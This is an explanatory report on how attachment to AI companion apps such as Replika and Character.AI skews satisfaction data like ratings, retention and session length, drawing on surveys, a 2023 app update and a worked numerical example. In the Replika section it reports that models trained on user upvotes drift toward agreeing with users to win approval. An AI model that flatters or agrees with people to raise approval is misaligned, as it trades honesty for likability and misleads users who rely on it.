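# How emotional attachment to AI companions distorts user satisfaction data

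## What companion apps measure and how attachment can affect it

A companion app is a chatbot sold mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The user picks or designs a character, names it and talks to it, sometimes for years. Replika, which launched in 2017, lets users choose whether the character is a friend or a romantic partner. Other well-known apps are Character.AI, Chai and PolyBuzz. According to Appetizer Mobile (2025), the app-store tracker Appfigures counts an app as a companion app if users can talk with synthetic characters "meant to embody an actual personality". Academic definitions put more emphasis on time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites one that requires the AI to have enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to maintain a long-term relationship with the user.

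A company that runs a companion app cannot easily tell whether the app is good for its users, but it can measure ratings, minutes of use, return visits and payments. When a company treats one of these figures as a sign that users are pleased, the figure is a satisfaction signal. This is reasonable for most products, because people who dislike a game or a to-do list stop opening it. But a companion app sells something closer to a relationship, and people stay in relationships for many reasons besides being pleased with them. The same figures may therefore mean something different when many users are lonely, attached or dependent.

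### Users and income

User counts vary widely with the definition of a user. According to Appetizer Mobile, people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times from the Apple and Google stores by July 2025, but one person can install several apps and abandon them all within a day. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat et al., 2026) reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, but that figure does not measure how many still open the app. Monthly use is a stricter measure, and Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews.

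Many more people seek company from general chatbots than from companion apps. Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, scanned 110 companion platforms and concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools still dominate. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion. Some people also use companion apps for practical problems, including about a tenth of Replika users in another study.

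The broadest American figure comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey in which 27% of adult internet users said they had used a chatbot for a social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. Using one for amusement counted, so the group includes many people with little or no attachment. Of this group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. In the same group, 31% called their AI a friend, and 24% said they would miss it "a lot" if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. That 24% equals about 6.5% of American adults online, which is probably a better estimate of how many users are attached than the 27% figure.

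British surveys give similar proportions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults about their use of language models. It found that 31% of regular users sought personal or emotional support from the models, while only a small minority used companion apps. TechWorldBD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025) covers a survey by the government's AI Security Institute, which found that one adult in three used AI, including voice assistants, for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so every day.

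The wording of the question matters even more in surveys of young people. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in November 2026 that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. In a Gallup survey published the same month, 33% of more than 16,000 young people around the world said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). The two surveys covered different ages and countries, and respondents may interpret "having a companion" in very different ways.

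Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Appfigures put the sector's income at $82 million for the first half of 2025, which is small for so many downloads. Character.AI illustrates why, since only about 139,000 of its users, or 0.7%, paid for a subscription, although users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform, by 杨's account. Its advertising income rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, but the company was still losing $8 million a month, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. At the time, in October, it hoped for a bid that would keep the platform running and said it would otherwise shut it down.

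Companion apps that run advertisements can show more of them when users stay longer. But the company also pays for the computing power behind every message, so it can lose money on a devoted user who never pays. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, according to 杨. Its users spent 75 minutes a day on the app, but this does not establish that they were satisfied. Few paid, though many may have been too young or too poor to subscribe, so the low rate of payment does not establish that they were dissatisfied.

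### The signals and their two uses

The table lists the satisfaction signals available to a companion app, how each is usually interpreted, and something else that could produce the same figure.

| Signal | Usual reading | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply or conversation | The user liked or disliked it | Affection for the character, whatever the reply |
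| Stars for a reply, character or session | The same, on a finer scale | The same |
| Regenerated replies (the user asks for another answer to the same message) | The first reply disappointed | Curiosity about other turns the story could take |
| Session length, in minutes or messages | The conversation was enjoyable | Difficulty stopping |
| Retention | The product has lasting value | Habit, or fear of losing the character |
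| Subscriptions, renewals and cancellations | The product is worth its price | Reluctance to lose a shared history |
| Reviews in an app store | A considered overall verdict | Gratitude in a crisis, or anger after an update |

Thumbs ratings, star ratings and store reviews come only from users who choose to give them. Retention, the share of users still using a product a set number of days after they first used it, is calculated from everyone who joined. That makes it more complete than a rating but less informative, because it doesn't show why people came back. Session length has the same limitation and, because it is an average, can also hide large differences between users. An average of about 75 minutes a day could mean that all users spend about that long in the app, or that a tenth of them spend six hours and the rest about 43 minutes.

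Companies use these signals in two ways. One is business feedback: managers follow the signals on dashboards of running charts, and companies compare them in A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms that use recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos, learned that clicks were a poor guide to what users valued and moved to longer-term measures. In practice these were mostly retention and sustained engagement, which the platforms again treated as stand-ins for satisfaction.

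The other use is as training data. Engineers collect ratings, or choices between pairs of replies, and train a reward model, which is a model that predicts what people will approve of. (Some papers call it a preference model.) In the common version the reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and engineers adjust it until the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

matches people's actual choices as closely as possible. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of two points gives about 88%. The engineers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. With thumbs data the reward model can simply predict the chance of a thumbs-up. Behaviour can take the place of opinion as well, as in the formulas for engagement that Chai has published.

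The two uses differ in how easily someone can catch a mistake. A manager who knows that a few heavy users dominate a chart can discount it. With a reward model, engineers have to build in a correction, or any pattern in the ratings will shape replies for every user, including those who never rated anything. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, dispute the underlying assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them later. Ratings capture immediate comfort and relief better than a slow change in someone's friendships. Their paper synthesizes other people's findings and argues from them, with no new measurements of companion apps, but the point about timing holds for any rating that a user gives within seconds of reading a reply.

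### Attachment, dependence, loneliness, liking and wanting

Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot, which a person might show by being distressed at losing it. Psychologists hold that people form such bonds when someone or something seems safe and reliable, and Hwang and colleagues point out that a companion app seems both because it answers at any hour, costs little, and does not get annoyed. Attachment is not harmful in itself, and few would object to a person's attachment to a dog.

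Dependence is difficulty functioning without the chatbot, or continued use that the person wants to reduce and cannot. Researchers look for it with markers from the study of addiction. Hwang and colleagues use three: salience (the activity dominates a person's thinking and behaviour), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (unpleasant feelings when it stops). Grief at losing a companion would also raise the withdrawal score, and attachment predicts such grief even in people who function well, so a high score on that marker alone should not count as dependence. Users also find it hard to tell healthy use from dependence. In the Elon survey, 20% had asked an AI to help them judge which of the two described their own use of AI.

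Loneliness is the painful sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. It differs from being alone, and a person with many friends can feel it. The Gallup figures suggest that most young companion users are not isolated. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% were among the 33% with an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friend. A lonely person who gives a thumbs-up after a bad evening may be reporting real relief. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which companions reduced loneliness, with benefits most likely for people who already had a moderate social network.

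Research on reward and addiction distinguishes liking, which is how pleasant an experience is, from wanting, which is how strongly a person is drawn to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can still crave cigarettes after he stops enjoying them. Star ratings roughly measure liking, while retention and session length are closer to measures of wanting. A company that treats all three as measures of satisfaction assumes that liking and wanting change together, but they did not in a four-week trial described in its own section below.

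### Selection, weighting and judgement

Attachment can distort satisfaction signals by three routes, and each calls for a different remedy.

The selection effect occurs because people who stop using a product no longer rate it. A user who finds the character dull and deletes the app on day three, for example, never receives the survey on day thirty. To correct for this, a company has to count everyone who joined or survey some of those who left. The effect doesn't always favor the product. Someone who used a companion through a lonely winter, then made friends in the spring and stopped, should count as a success, but that person is missing from the ratings and counts as a failure in the retention figures.

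The weighting effect arises because heavy users supply more ratings and sessions than others. One person who rates fifty replies a week counts for as much as fifty people who rate one each. The effect is easy to remove by averaging each person's ratings before averaging across people. Payment data has an extreme form of the same problem, as Character.AI's subscription figures reflected the preferences of fewer than one user in a hundred.

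In the judgement effect, attachment changes the rating a person gives to the same experience. For example, two people receive the same clumsy reply, and only the one who loves the character gives it a thumbs-up. Reweighting cannot remove this distortion because the individual ratings are themselves distorted. To detect it, researchers need to have attached and unattached people judge the same conversation, or have the same person judge it before and after forming a bond. Attachment can also lower ratings, since the person most attached to a character may be the harshest critic of an update that changes its manner.

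Some evidence suggests that people's history with one chatbot affects how they see another. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a generic chatbot that had no designed personality. How participants saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. The two views differed at first but began to converge in the third week, after very little conversation. If users' views of a companion can carry over to a generic chatbot, then their ratings of that chatbot partly reflect the users themselves. However, the study measured perceptions, such as how much agency the chatbot seemed to have, not satisfaction. People who answer every questionnaire generously would also produce some of this pattern. The study therefore makes it plausible that attachment affects how users judge a chatbot, but it doesn't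 show how large the effect is.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and show how far selection and weighting can move a figure when nobody has done anything improper.

Suppose 1,000 people join a companion app and 100 of them become attached. After a month 80 of the attached users remain, along with 180 of the others. Each attached user gives 10 ratings a week, of which 90% are positive. Each other user gives 2, of which 60% are positive. The week's ratings are then:

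| Group | Users | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 80 | 800 | 720 |
| Others who stayed | 180 | 360 | 216 |
| Total | 260 | 1,160 | 936 |

The dashboard shows 80.7% approval (936 of 1,160 ratings). Attached users were 10% of those who joined, but they are 31% of those who remain and supply 69% of the ratings.

Counting each remaining person once removes the weighting effect. Approval falls to 69.2%, because the 180 other users then count for more in total than the 80 attached users. To remove the selection effect as well, the company would need the opinions of the 740 people who left. If 40% of them would have given positive ratings, approval across everyone who joined is (80 × 0.9 + 180 × 0.6 + 740 × 0.4) / 1,000, or 47.6%. That is 33 points below the dashboard figure, and most of the gap comes from leaving out the people who left.

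The weakest part of this calculation is the 40% figure for people who left, because it heavily affects the result and no dashboard contains it. If those people were mildly content and simply no longer needed the app, and 70% of them approved of it, approval across everyone who joined would be 69.8% and the selection effect would nearly disappear. A company that has never asked its former users doesn't know which case applies.

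The judgement effect cannot be detected from the totals, because there would be 720 thumbs-up under either of two explanations. Attached users may approve of 90% of replies because the app serves them better, drawing on a long record of their conversations. Or they may receive much the same replies as everyone else and would have approved of 60% before the bond formed.

Suppose the same app runs an A/B test of a more affectionate character. Approval rises from 90% to 95% among attached users and drops from 60% to 52% among the others, and nobody changes how often they rate. The dashboard's approval rate rises from 80.7% to 81.7%, while approval counted per person falls from 69.2% to 65.2%. Random assignment does not correct this, because attached users are overrepresented among the raters of both versions. The company would ship the change because the dashboard figure improved, even though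 approval fell in the group that makes up 180 of its 260 remaining users. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would also tend to score the more affectionate character higher.

The gap between 80.7% and 47.6% shows that the sample is biased, but does not by itself show harm. The example doesn't show whether the 80 attached users are worse off than before they joined, and they may be the people for whom the app works best. Finding out would require measuring how they are doing by some means other than their ratings of the app.

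## Replika: strong bonds, favourable reports and the 2023 change to the app

Replika's staff have explained in posts, interviews and a talk how users' votes reach the model, so readers can partly trace how a thumbs-up affects the product.

### From a user's vote to the next model

A Replika user who presses on a message can upvote or downvote it, and a longer press brings up four more labels: love, funny, offensive and meaningless. On its help page, Replika explains that an upvote means the message made sense and the user liked it, so a single tap cannot record that a reply was sweet but made no sense. Replika also tells users there that feedback helps their own Replika learn, so a person may upvote "I missed you" simply to hear it again. In *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, Xie and Pentina found that many of the 14 users they interviewed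 deliberately trained the character to give answers they liked.

The most detailed account of how the company used the votes is Fedorenko's 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"). Fedorenko described how Replika replaced GPT-3, an OpenAI model it had been paying to use, with its own model. The team took GPT-2, an older model that anyone could download, trained it further on Twitter conversations, and tested different sizes on live users. It compared them by the share of upvotes, which the slides call the target metric. To raise that share, the team trained the new model on old GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. Fedorenko ended with the hope that Replika could keep improving the model to suit its users and so make them happy.

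This is simpler than training a reward model because the votes only filter the training data, but the people who vote still shape the replies for everyone. Xie and Pentina describe a second use of the votes, in which the app chose among about a million stored replies by the fraction of upvotes each had received. Neither account gives the share of votes that came from Replika's most devoted users, or mentions any correction for people who vote far more often than others.

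In an undated post on safety, Replika acknowledged that votes can lead the model to put likability ahead of accuracy, because users upvote replies that agree with them and the model then agrees too much. The post also gives some reason to trust the votes, since in A/B tests weaker models drew more "meaningless" flags and stronger ones drew fewer "offensive" flags. More worrying is a planned feature called Relationship Bond, which would score users on how kindly they treated the character, reward them for it and help guide later training. That could give extra influence to people who already treat the software as a friend.

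During a session, Replika may also ask, "How does this conversation make you feel?" In the safety post, the company listed the possible answers as happy, neutral and sad, and said it monitored the totals. On a help page, it lists them as better, the same and worse, and says that feedback helps train the AI. The second wording is an improvement, since a grieving person may be sad at the end of a conversation that helped. But users can swipe the question away, and an answer given on the spot cannot show whether the person slept better or rang a friend the next day.

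Eugenia Kuyda, who founded and ran Replika, has set a more ambitious goal. In early 2023 she said in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda* that the company's guiding metric should be some form of human happiness, and that it already measured how people felt after conversations. In a later interview, Pioneers of AI's *Replika is building your next friend*, she preferred "human flourishing", because a bereaved person can be unhappy and still be doing well. She also warned that companions built to maximise engagement would turn out badly. These aims are sensible, but she described the flourishing metric as something still to be created, whereas the upvote share was already being used to steer a model in 2021.

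Dewey, an outsider, guessed in *Replika and virtual friends* that the company A/B tests models to find the replies that get the most engagement. Replika has confirmed the A/B tests but describes their target as upvotes. Its accounts do not show that it trained its model to lengthen sessions.

Attachment later limited testing too. In an interview during the protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, Kuyda said a company cannot A/B test models on users who have formed attachments, according to a summary in TBPN Digest, *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025). Replika was still running a small model from 2020 for people who refused to switch. If the company does keep attached users out of its tests, the results describe only its other users, whereas one would expect a dashboard to overrepresent attached users.

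### How strong the bonds are

Xie and Pentina based their framework on attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed in his work on children and parents. In this theory, a person stays close to an attachment figure, turns to it for comfort, gains the confidence to explore from it and is distressed by separation. Nine of the 14 interviewees reported some attachment to their Replika, and those who felt close to it expected to be sad or to miss it if they had to stop using it. Many had downloaded the app during the pandemic because they were lonely, and some after a breakup or during an illness. One said the time he spent with the chatbot had harmed his life offline, which was closer to dependence than anything the others reported.

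Heavy use did not reliably indicate attachment. One man had taken two Replikas to levels 37 and 43, higher than most of the group had reached, but felt no bond because they were "merely programs". Another had been attached but became indifferent after social distancing eased, because he found the replies annoying compared with real company.

The sample is small and leans towards enthusiasts. The researchers messaged 42 people who had recently posted more than once in a Replika forum on Reddit, and 12 of them agreed to talk. How participants are recruited may even determine whether a study finds a bond at all. Xie and Pentina contrast two earlier studies. In one, recruits who chatted with a bot named Mitsuku felt less of a relationship over time. In the other, 18 existing Replika users described a relationship that deepened. Replika was the more advanced program, but its users had also chosen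 it and kept using it.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 101 users from Replika forums to rate eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member. The users rated Replika above a close friend on closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only the family member. However, 72% of them had monthly subscriptions, so they are far from typical of people who download companion apps.

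In a second survey, the same team asked 120 users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika (74.9) as at losing their favourite other app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than any of the other products, though less than a pet (74.8). A company that asked only about disappointment would have missed this difference between attachment and ordinary liking. Replika's chief executive helped distribute the survey through official channels, which probably attracted loyal users again.

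Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users and a comparison group of 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users reported far more love for the chatbot (6.6 against 2.4) and more willingness to confide in it. They were also more depressed (4.3 against 3.1), although a survey at one point in time cannot show whether depression led them to Replika or resulted from using it. Their loneliness scores were higher too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

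The two groups hardly differed in their trust in the chatbot's competence (4.6 for Replika, 4.5 for ChatGPT). This could mean that people can love a chatbot without overrating its advice, which would count against a broad judgement effect. But if Replika gave worse advice than ChatGPT, its users' equal trust would be too generous. The survey did not test the quality of the advice.

One of the 15 Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed gives a clearer example of a judgement effect. Her Replika had produced sexually violent text during role-play, and she had nightmares for several days. She decided that hurtful messages were "not them" and came from programming the characters could not control. She could be furious with the company and still rate the character highly. All 15 users reported benefits for their mental health. One woman, who had stopped leaving home because of a visible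 disability, wrote a plan with her Replika for going out again. Nearly all said they would still prefer a human relationship if circumstances allowed.

Two studies of forum posts examine harm more directly. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021, and described a form of emotional dependence in which users felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, studied 111 later posts and their comments, and found users who felt betrayed or abandoned after an update or a bug. Forum posts can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are. De Freitas and colleagues add that research of this kind cannot show whether the app harms people or whether people who are already struggling are more likely to use it. This objection is fair, and it applies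 equally to positive testimonials.

### The February 2023 update

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. The role-play had been a subscription feature, and Kuyda had estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that perhaps 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. Characters that used to return a user's advances now replied with lines such as "let's change the subject". The company had not warned users, and they did not know whether the change was permanent.

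One user quoted in PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* mourned "a loving companion who was happy and excited to see me". Replika's parent company, Luka, said it had never intended the app for erotic role-play, while users pointed to advertisements that had promised sexual relationships. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka partly reversed the change. TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back* reports that people who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version, but newer users could not.

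De Freitas and colleagues treated the update as a natural experiment, an event they did not control but could use to compare behaviour before and after. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify the emotion in each.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
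| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms for mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Because posting quadrupled, the share of negative posts is more informative than the number. The daily share rose by 11 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. It also rose far more than after another Replika update in June 2023. The season or a general dislike of updates is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

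The mental health figures are weaker evidence. The 63 posts may have come from fewer than 63 people, and the forum probably attracted distressed users who had never posted before. The software also mislabelled posts. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, only 65 clearly expressed sadness, though 60 of the 100 tied it to changes in the user's Replika. "Joyful" posts also increased after the update, but many of them were irony, nostalgia or tips for getting around the filter. A company that tracked its users' mood with such software would have counted some complaints about the update as positive responses.

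Store ratings are a poor measure of how users react to an event like this, because a lifetime average can stay high even when many users are angry. Before the update, Xie and Pentina reported that Replika averaged 4.3 out of 5 from about 350,000 ratings on Google Play and 4.6 from about 159,000 on Apple's store. If every rating counted equally, 10,000 new one-star reviews would have lowered the Google average only to 4.2.

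To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them scored 50.6 out of 100 on mourning, against 8.5 for those who read that nothing had changed. An offer to restore the old version lowered the score for a cold companion to 39.0. In another experiment, 302 users imagined an update that improved their companion. Mourning still rose slightly, from 13.9 to 21.4, when the companion understood language better. It was 40.0 when the improvement let the companion love hundreds of other users at once. Participants were predicting how they would feel, and their predictions may be wrong. But the pattern suggests that attached users can rate an update lower even while agreeing that it made the app more capable.

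### Loss or withdrawal

The reaction to the February update fits two accounts of how Replika had affected these users. They may have lost something that was good for them, as people do when a friend moves away. Or the app may have become a habit they found hard to control, and the update interrupted it. In either case, we would expect grief, anger and pressure on the company to reverse the change.

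The experiments suggest loss more than withdrawal. Participants mourned a companion that had only become cold, so sexual content was not essential to the reaction. They also mourned one that had become better at conversation, which a craving for conversation would not obviously explain. And 40 of the 100 sad posts checked by hand were about losing a particular Replika altogether, whereas a person in withdrawal might be expected to accept a substitute.

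De Freitas and colleagues interpret users' relief at the offer to restore the old version as a response to the return of a lost identity. But dependence on the app could also explain the relief, just as smokers feel better when they get their cigarettes back, so it does not help to decide between the two explanations.

Some of the anger can be explained without attachment. Replika charged up to $299.99 for a lifetime subscription, then removed a feature that people had paid for. About 38% of the negative posts contained words such as refund, money, company or rejection. Users also complained that conversations had become worse outside erotic role-play, so some of the low opinion of the app may have reflected a real drop in quality.

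Distinguishing loss from withdrawal would require data on the same users over time. The data would need to show whether the angriest users had already been trying to cut down, whether they were better or worse off six months later, and whether those who got the old version back did any better than those who left. The forum data stop at the end of February, when negative posts were still above their earlier level on nearly every day. The protest is therefore good evidence that the bond was strong, but it doesn't show how much good the bond was doing.

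### The case that the praise is earned

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from experiments that do not rely on Replika enthusiasts. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three co-authors randomly assigned people to one of several activities, including talking with an AI companion, talking with another person and watching YouTube videos, and measured their loneliness before and after. Talking with the AI reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a person and more than watching videos. In a further study, the reductions continued over a week of use. Feeling heard seemed to explain more of the effect than the chatbot's competence did.

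This design largely avoids the selection and weighting effects, and most participants had little time to become attached, so a judgement effect is less likely. Participants also underestimated how much the conversation would relieve their loneliness, which counts against the idea that people exaggerate what companions do for them. De Freitas and colleagues are justified in citing this work as causal evidence.

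This causal evidence covers only minutes and days, though. Participants reported their own loneliness soon after the conversation, when relief would be greatest. A painkiller would pass a similar test even if taking it every day for two years were unwise. A week is also too short to establish whether someone sees friends less often as a result, or whether the effect lasts once the novelty has gone.

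The best-known evidence on long-term users is a survey by Maples and colleagues at Stanford of 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical students but felt they had a good deal of social support. About 3%, or some 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. A star rating would not capture such a benefit, which would matter a great deal even if only a few of the reports were true.

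The survey cannot show how many of the 30 students would have remained suicidal without the app, because it had no comparison group and suicidal thoughts often pass with time or with other help. It also covered users, so it would tend to miss students who had tried Replika in a crisis, found it useless and left. In its introduction, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO* said that some 3% of users "got relief from suicidal ideation", which presents what some students reported as an effect on users in general. Applied to Replika's 30 million sign-ups, 3% would be 900,000 people, a figure the survey does not support.

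Kuyda has described users who came to Replika in abusive relationships or without self-confidence, and whose lives then improved. These cases are believable, and they match what Manoli and colleagues heard in interviews. But people with good outcomes are more likely to write to the company, and Replika's *Introducing Advanced AI mode* says that the company reads thousands of letters, reviews and community posts when deciding what to build. A longer randomised test, such as the four-week trial described below, would be more informative than more letters. That trial found no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social health.

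## Character.AI: who keeps using it and how they fare a year later

Most of what researchers know about Replika's users comes from people who were still using the app. Two Stanford-led surveys of Character.AI users allow a better test of retention, because the second followed up with people after about a year and included some who had stopped using it. On Character.AI, people can chat with characters made by other users, including fictional heroes, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, or write their own.

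### The first survey

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The paper appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only those who had used the app for more than a month and talked with at least three characters. Half had used it for over a year. The sample therefore excluded anyone who had tried the app for a week and deleted it. A subgroup of 237 participants also shared their chat histories, which totaled 464,687 messages.

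The team measured well-being with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging, each rated from 1 to 7. A separate scale measured how intensively people used the app. It combined the time they spent each day, the number of characters they could confide in, and their agreement with statements such as being proud to tell others about their use or being sorry if the characters disappeared. A high score therefore reflects a mix of heavy use, approval and attachment, much as a company's satisfaction signals do.

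Estimates of how many people used the app for companionship depended on how the researchers measured it. Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a character. Among those who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. That last figure probably overstates attachment, since a romantic scene may just be a story the user enjoys writing. A company that relied on users' stated reasons would still miss many people who regard a character as a friend.

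People who used the app more intensively reported higher well-being. But those who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons, roughly the same as the gap between single participants and those with a partner. Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being when the researchers identified it from people's descriptions or their chats.

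Among people who used Character.AI mainly for reasons other than companionship, well-being rose by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of intensity of use (a standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average). Among those who came mainly for companionship, heavy users were doing no better than light users, so time in the app would not have indicated how well they were doing. This contrast rests on only about 130 people, however, and it did not appear when the researchers identified companionship from descriptions or chats.

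Similarly, people in the companionship group who were more willing to share personal matters with a character had lower well-being, whereas among the other users, those more willing to share had slightly higher well-being. In human relationships, opening up usually goes with feeling better. One possible reason for the difference is that the conversations in which people revealed most were often about emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%). People in that state would have low well-being whether or not the chatbot helped them.

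Participants with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were somewhat more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. They also had lower well-being, and companionship use did not appear to make up for it. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a news article about the study, makes the stronger claim that such users "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The study surveyed each person only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's loneliness changed.

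The article also reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks, but the coefficients Zhang and colleagues give show it went with better well-being. For people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, well-being rose by 0.36 points per standard deviation of intensity, compared with 0.14 points for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger than average. Isolated heavy users may have benefited from the app, or they may have been more sociable and energetic than other isolated people.

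### Who stayed

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025. After an average of 12 months, 439 of them responded to a follow-up, of whom 331 still used Character.AI and 108 had stopped.

Greater intensity at the start predicted staying. About three people stayed for each one who left, and these odds nearly doubled with each additional standard deviation of intensity (odds ratio 1.95). Leaving other characteristics aside, a person one standard deviation above the average would have had about an 86% chance of staying, and a person one standard deviation below it about 61%.

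People who came for companionship or confided in the characters were not clearly more or less likely to stay. Heavy users were more likely to stay, whatever had brought them to the app, but they tended to move towards companionship over the year. Among the 331 people who stayed, the number who described their relationship with the characters in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. A company therefore cannot assume that people who signed up for entertainment still use the app for that reason.

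### How they fared

The researchers found that heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly, through continued heavy use. People who were one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start were still 0.42 standard deviations above average a year later. For each standard deviation of intensity at that point, well-being was 0.08 standard deviations lower than expected from people's earlier answers. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.03.

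That number is very small, equivalent to roughly 0.04 of a point on the seven-point scale. If 100 users were ranked by well-being, a difference of that size would move someone in the middle down by about one place. Well-being at the first survey predicted well-being at the second much better, with a coefficient of 0.75.

The researchers then asked whether time with other people explained the link. Participants who were more engaged with the app at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time this way had lower well-being. The table gives the results for three kinds of engagement, in standard deviations of well-being.

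| Kind of engagement | Early engagement, through continued engagement | Later engagement, through less time in person | Later engagement, link that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding in characters | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, lower in-person contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the association between intensity and lower well-being. That is too little to support their conclusion that it "mainly explained" the lower well-being. The part that runs through in-person time is −0.02, and the part that remains is −0.06. The remaining part was not statistically significant, which means only that the data cannot rule out zero. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 331 continuing users, the remaining part grew to −0.11 and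 was significant.

The figures in the first column are also statistically weak. Their p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a result, ranged from 0.025 to 0.048, not far below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A fourth version, based on how much people said they used the app for companionship, missed the cut-off at 0.103. Researchers who test the same question four times normally use a stricter cut-off, and none of these four results would meet it. The in-person results are stronger, with p-values of 0.004 or less.

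### Cause, drop-out and the people who stopped

The second survey measured app use, time with people and well-being at once. Someone who lost a job in the eighth month might have become unhappy, stopped going out and talked to characters more, and their answers would look just like those of someone the app had harmed. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start of the study, which accounts for people who were already unhappy then but not for people who became unhappy during the year.

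They also ran a simulation in which they replaced people's later use with a blend of earlier and later use. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the share of earlier use grew. This could happen because unhappiness partly drives use, or because the app's effect fades with time. The simulation cannot show which explanation is right because the blend contains no new measurements.

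Another study, covered by PsyPost, found some evidence that loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this use deepened their loneliness over time. The researchers called the analysis exploratory, and in one of their tests greater chatbot use was not followed by lower social connection. Only random assignment could properly separate the two effects, and neither Stanford-led survey assigned anyone to use the app or to stop.

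Drop-out is a further difficulty. Of the original participants, 63% did not return, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. This selection effect left the follow-up on heavy use with too few heavy users, and too few of the happy users who might have spoken well of the app.

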